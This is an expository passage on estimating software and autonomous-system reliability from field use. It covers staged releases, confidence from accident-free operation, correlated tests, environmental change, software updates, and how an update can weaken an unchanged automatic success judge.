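In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users first, then to more if it works well. The first stage samples real demands, including combinations that nobody thought to test. If the early users are typical, the company can estimate the deployment missing mass directly by applying the Good-Turing estimator to their failures.

A class with probability p needs about 3/p demands for a 95% chance of appearing, which is the same rule of thumb as for failure-free tests. The next table shows how long a first stage with 10,000 demands a day would need to run.

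| Frequency of the class | Demands for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 10,000 demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 300 days |

Developers usually need more field data to see a failure in a class of demands than to see the class itself. If the system fails on one in ten demands in a class, they need about ten times as many demands to have the same chance of seeing a failure as of seeing the class at all.

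Users may be harmed while the developers are learning from field use. A staged release limits the harm while the developers respond, though it doesn't reduce the number of demands needed to expose a failure. Suppose a service receives a million demands a day and fails on one in 10,000, and the developers take three days to diagnose and fix the problem. In that time, about 300 failures occur with a full release, compared with about three if the release gets 1% of the traffic. If each failure could kill someone, three is still too many, so the developers need other protection before release, such as worst-case bounds for a listed profile and run-time checks.

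Human supervisors can also prevent harm, but then nobody learns what would have happened without them. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot completes 500 runs with no known accident, but people intervene in 12 of them. The share of runs that would have ended in an accident without intervention is therefore between 0 and 2.4%. The 95% upper bound on the accident probability is 3.9% if all 12 runs are counted as failures and about 0.6% if they are all counted as successes. The lower bound is too optimistic if any intervention prevented an accident.

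Early users may also differ from later ones. Yang and colleagues imagine a fleet with success rates of 88%, 86% and 72% at three equally busy sites. A pilot at the first two would give an estimate of 87%, but the rate for the whole fleet is 82%. Choosing pilot users at random from existing customers would help, but would still miss people who join later. A small pilot also can't reproduce changes that occur only when nearly everyone uses the system. Developers therefore have to check at each stage whether the mix of demands has changed.

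### Confidence from accident-free operation

After a period without accidents, a company may want to know how long it can expect its good record to continue. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate the probability of completing a further period without an accident. Here a "failure" is an accident caused by the self-driving system, and a demand might be a trip or a kilometre. Let f(q) describe the assessor's beliefs about the pfd, q, before operation begins. After T accident-free demands, the probability of completing another F without an accident is

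R = ∫(1 − q)^(T+F) f(q) dq ÷ ∫(1 − q)^T f(q) dq

Few assessors could justify a complete f(q). Bishop and colleagues ask for only one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults and its pfd is therefore exactly zero. They then use the most pessimistic f(q) compatible with P. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, had shown that this puts all the remaining probability on a single value of q, so that

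R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The assessor uses the q that makes R smallest, which lies between the extremes. A system with a very high q would almost certainly have had an accident already, and one with a very low q would probably not have one in the next period.

With P = 0.9, the company can be 94% confident of avoiding an accident for five times as long as it has operated so far. The period for which it can be about 95% confident depends heavily on P. It is five times as long as past operation if P is 0.92, equally long if P is 0.82, and only a fifth as long if P is 0.5.

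These periods are amounts of operation, so a growing fleet uses them up faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, further operation equal to k times the total so far takes √(k + 1) − 1 times the calendar time so far. With k = 5, one accident-free year supports confidence for about another 1.45 years. Five accident-free years support it for about another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the company then doubles its production rate.

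The argument assumes that demands are independent and have the same accident probability, that neither the vehicles nor their use changes, and that no accident has occurred. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial P is plausible for a simple safety system on a mine truck, but generally not for the complex software of cars on public roads. For these cars, they suggest replacing "zero" with a very low pfd, which works only over periods short enough for the resulting risk to be negligible. After a single accident, a pfd of zero is no longer possible, and the method gives no confidence in future operation.

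If assessors doubt that test outcomes are independent, additional failure-free tests can eventually lower their confidence in a system. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao considered assessors who assigned a 5% probability to successive outcomes being positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 1 in 10,000 first rose and then fell towards zero. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, a system with a pfd just above that limit would have an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. An extremely long run of successes may therefore be a reason to check whether the demands are too similar or failures are going unnoticed.

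### When the environment changes

When the environment changes, the accident probability can no longer be assumed to stay constant. If the change makes driving safer, the old record is still usable because it gives a conservative estimate. Bishop and colleagues expect that roads may become safer for driverless cars as more traffic becomes automated. The old record can overstate future safety if conditions become more dangerous.

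As with the missing mass, part of the evidence would still apply if the density ratio were limited. If no demand becomes more than twice as common, the accident probability can at most double, and for rare accidents the future period that the evidence supports is about half as long. With P = 0.9, that period falls from five times the length of past operation to about two and a half times.

Without such a limit, a fault that rarely mattered before could cause an accident almost immediately. The only remaining support for confidence is the belief that the system has no faults, so guaranteed confidence falls from 94% to the original 90%. The 90% holds only if that belief covers every demand in the new environment. For example, evidence that a truck's software is fault-free in a dry mine may not apply in snow.

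### What survives an update

Software updates also limit how much field evidence accumulates for each version. If a company receives 100,000 demands a month and replaces its model every month, the lowest 95% upper bound it can get on a version's failure probability per demand is about 3 in 100,000, even if that version never fails. Ten years of failure-free service would not improve that bound unless evidence from one version could be applied to the next.

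Some field evidence can still be used after the software changes. An update may change every failure rate θᵢ but leave most of the usage probabilities pᵢ the same, so a log of user requests remains useful, and developers can replay those requests with the new version before release. A new feature may instead change what people ask for while leaving the failure rates of the old functions almost the same. Yang and colleagues recommend checking which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, and discarding it only if those assumptions no longer hold.

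Developers often argue that an update is at least as good as the version it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much this claim is worth. If the old version's pfd is known to be a, and the probability that the new version is no worse is c, the expected pfd of the new version is at most

1 − (1 − a)c

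With a = 1 in 10,000 and c = 99%, the limit is about 0.0101, roughly 100 times the old pfd. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new version is worse, because the worst case assumes that it would then fail on every demand.

A little testing removes most of this pessimism, because a version that always fails would fail its first test. After 100 failure-free demands, the same kind of worst-case calculation gives an expected pfd of about 0.00014. Those demands must come from the deployment mix, so the first stage of a release is a good source.

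Littlewood and colleagues also show that beliefs about the old version can be too optimistic as a prior for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version's pfd is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The update leaves a pfd of 1 in 1,000 unchanged but improves a pfd of 1 in 10 to 1 in 500. After 100 failure-free tests, an assessor who used the old beliefs would practically rule out 1 in 10 and expect a pfd of about 0.0010. The correct figure is about 0.0015, because 100 failure-free tests are almost as likely with a pfd of 1 in 500 as with 1 in 1,000.

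An update can also make an unchanged monitor less reliable. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies an automatic judge that decides from camera images whether a physical task succeeded. The rate of unnoticed failures is the failure rate times the share of failures the judge misses. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2%, but the remaining failures are harder to see, so the share missed rises from 10% to 40%. Unnoticed failures then fall only from 1% to 0.8% of tasks. A developer who assumed the judge still missed 10% of failures would expect 0.2%. People have to check a fresh sample of the tasks the judge accepted to measure the new miss rate.
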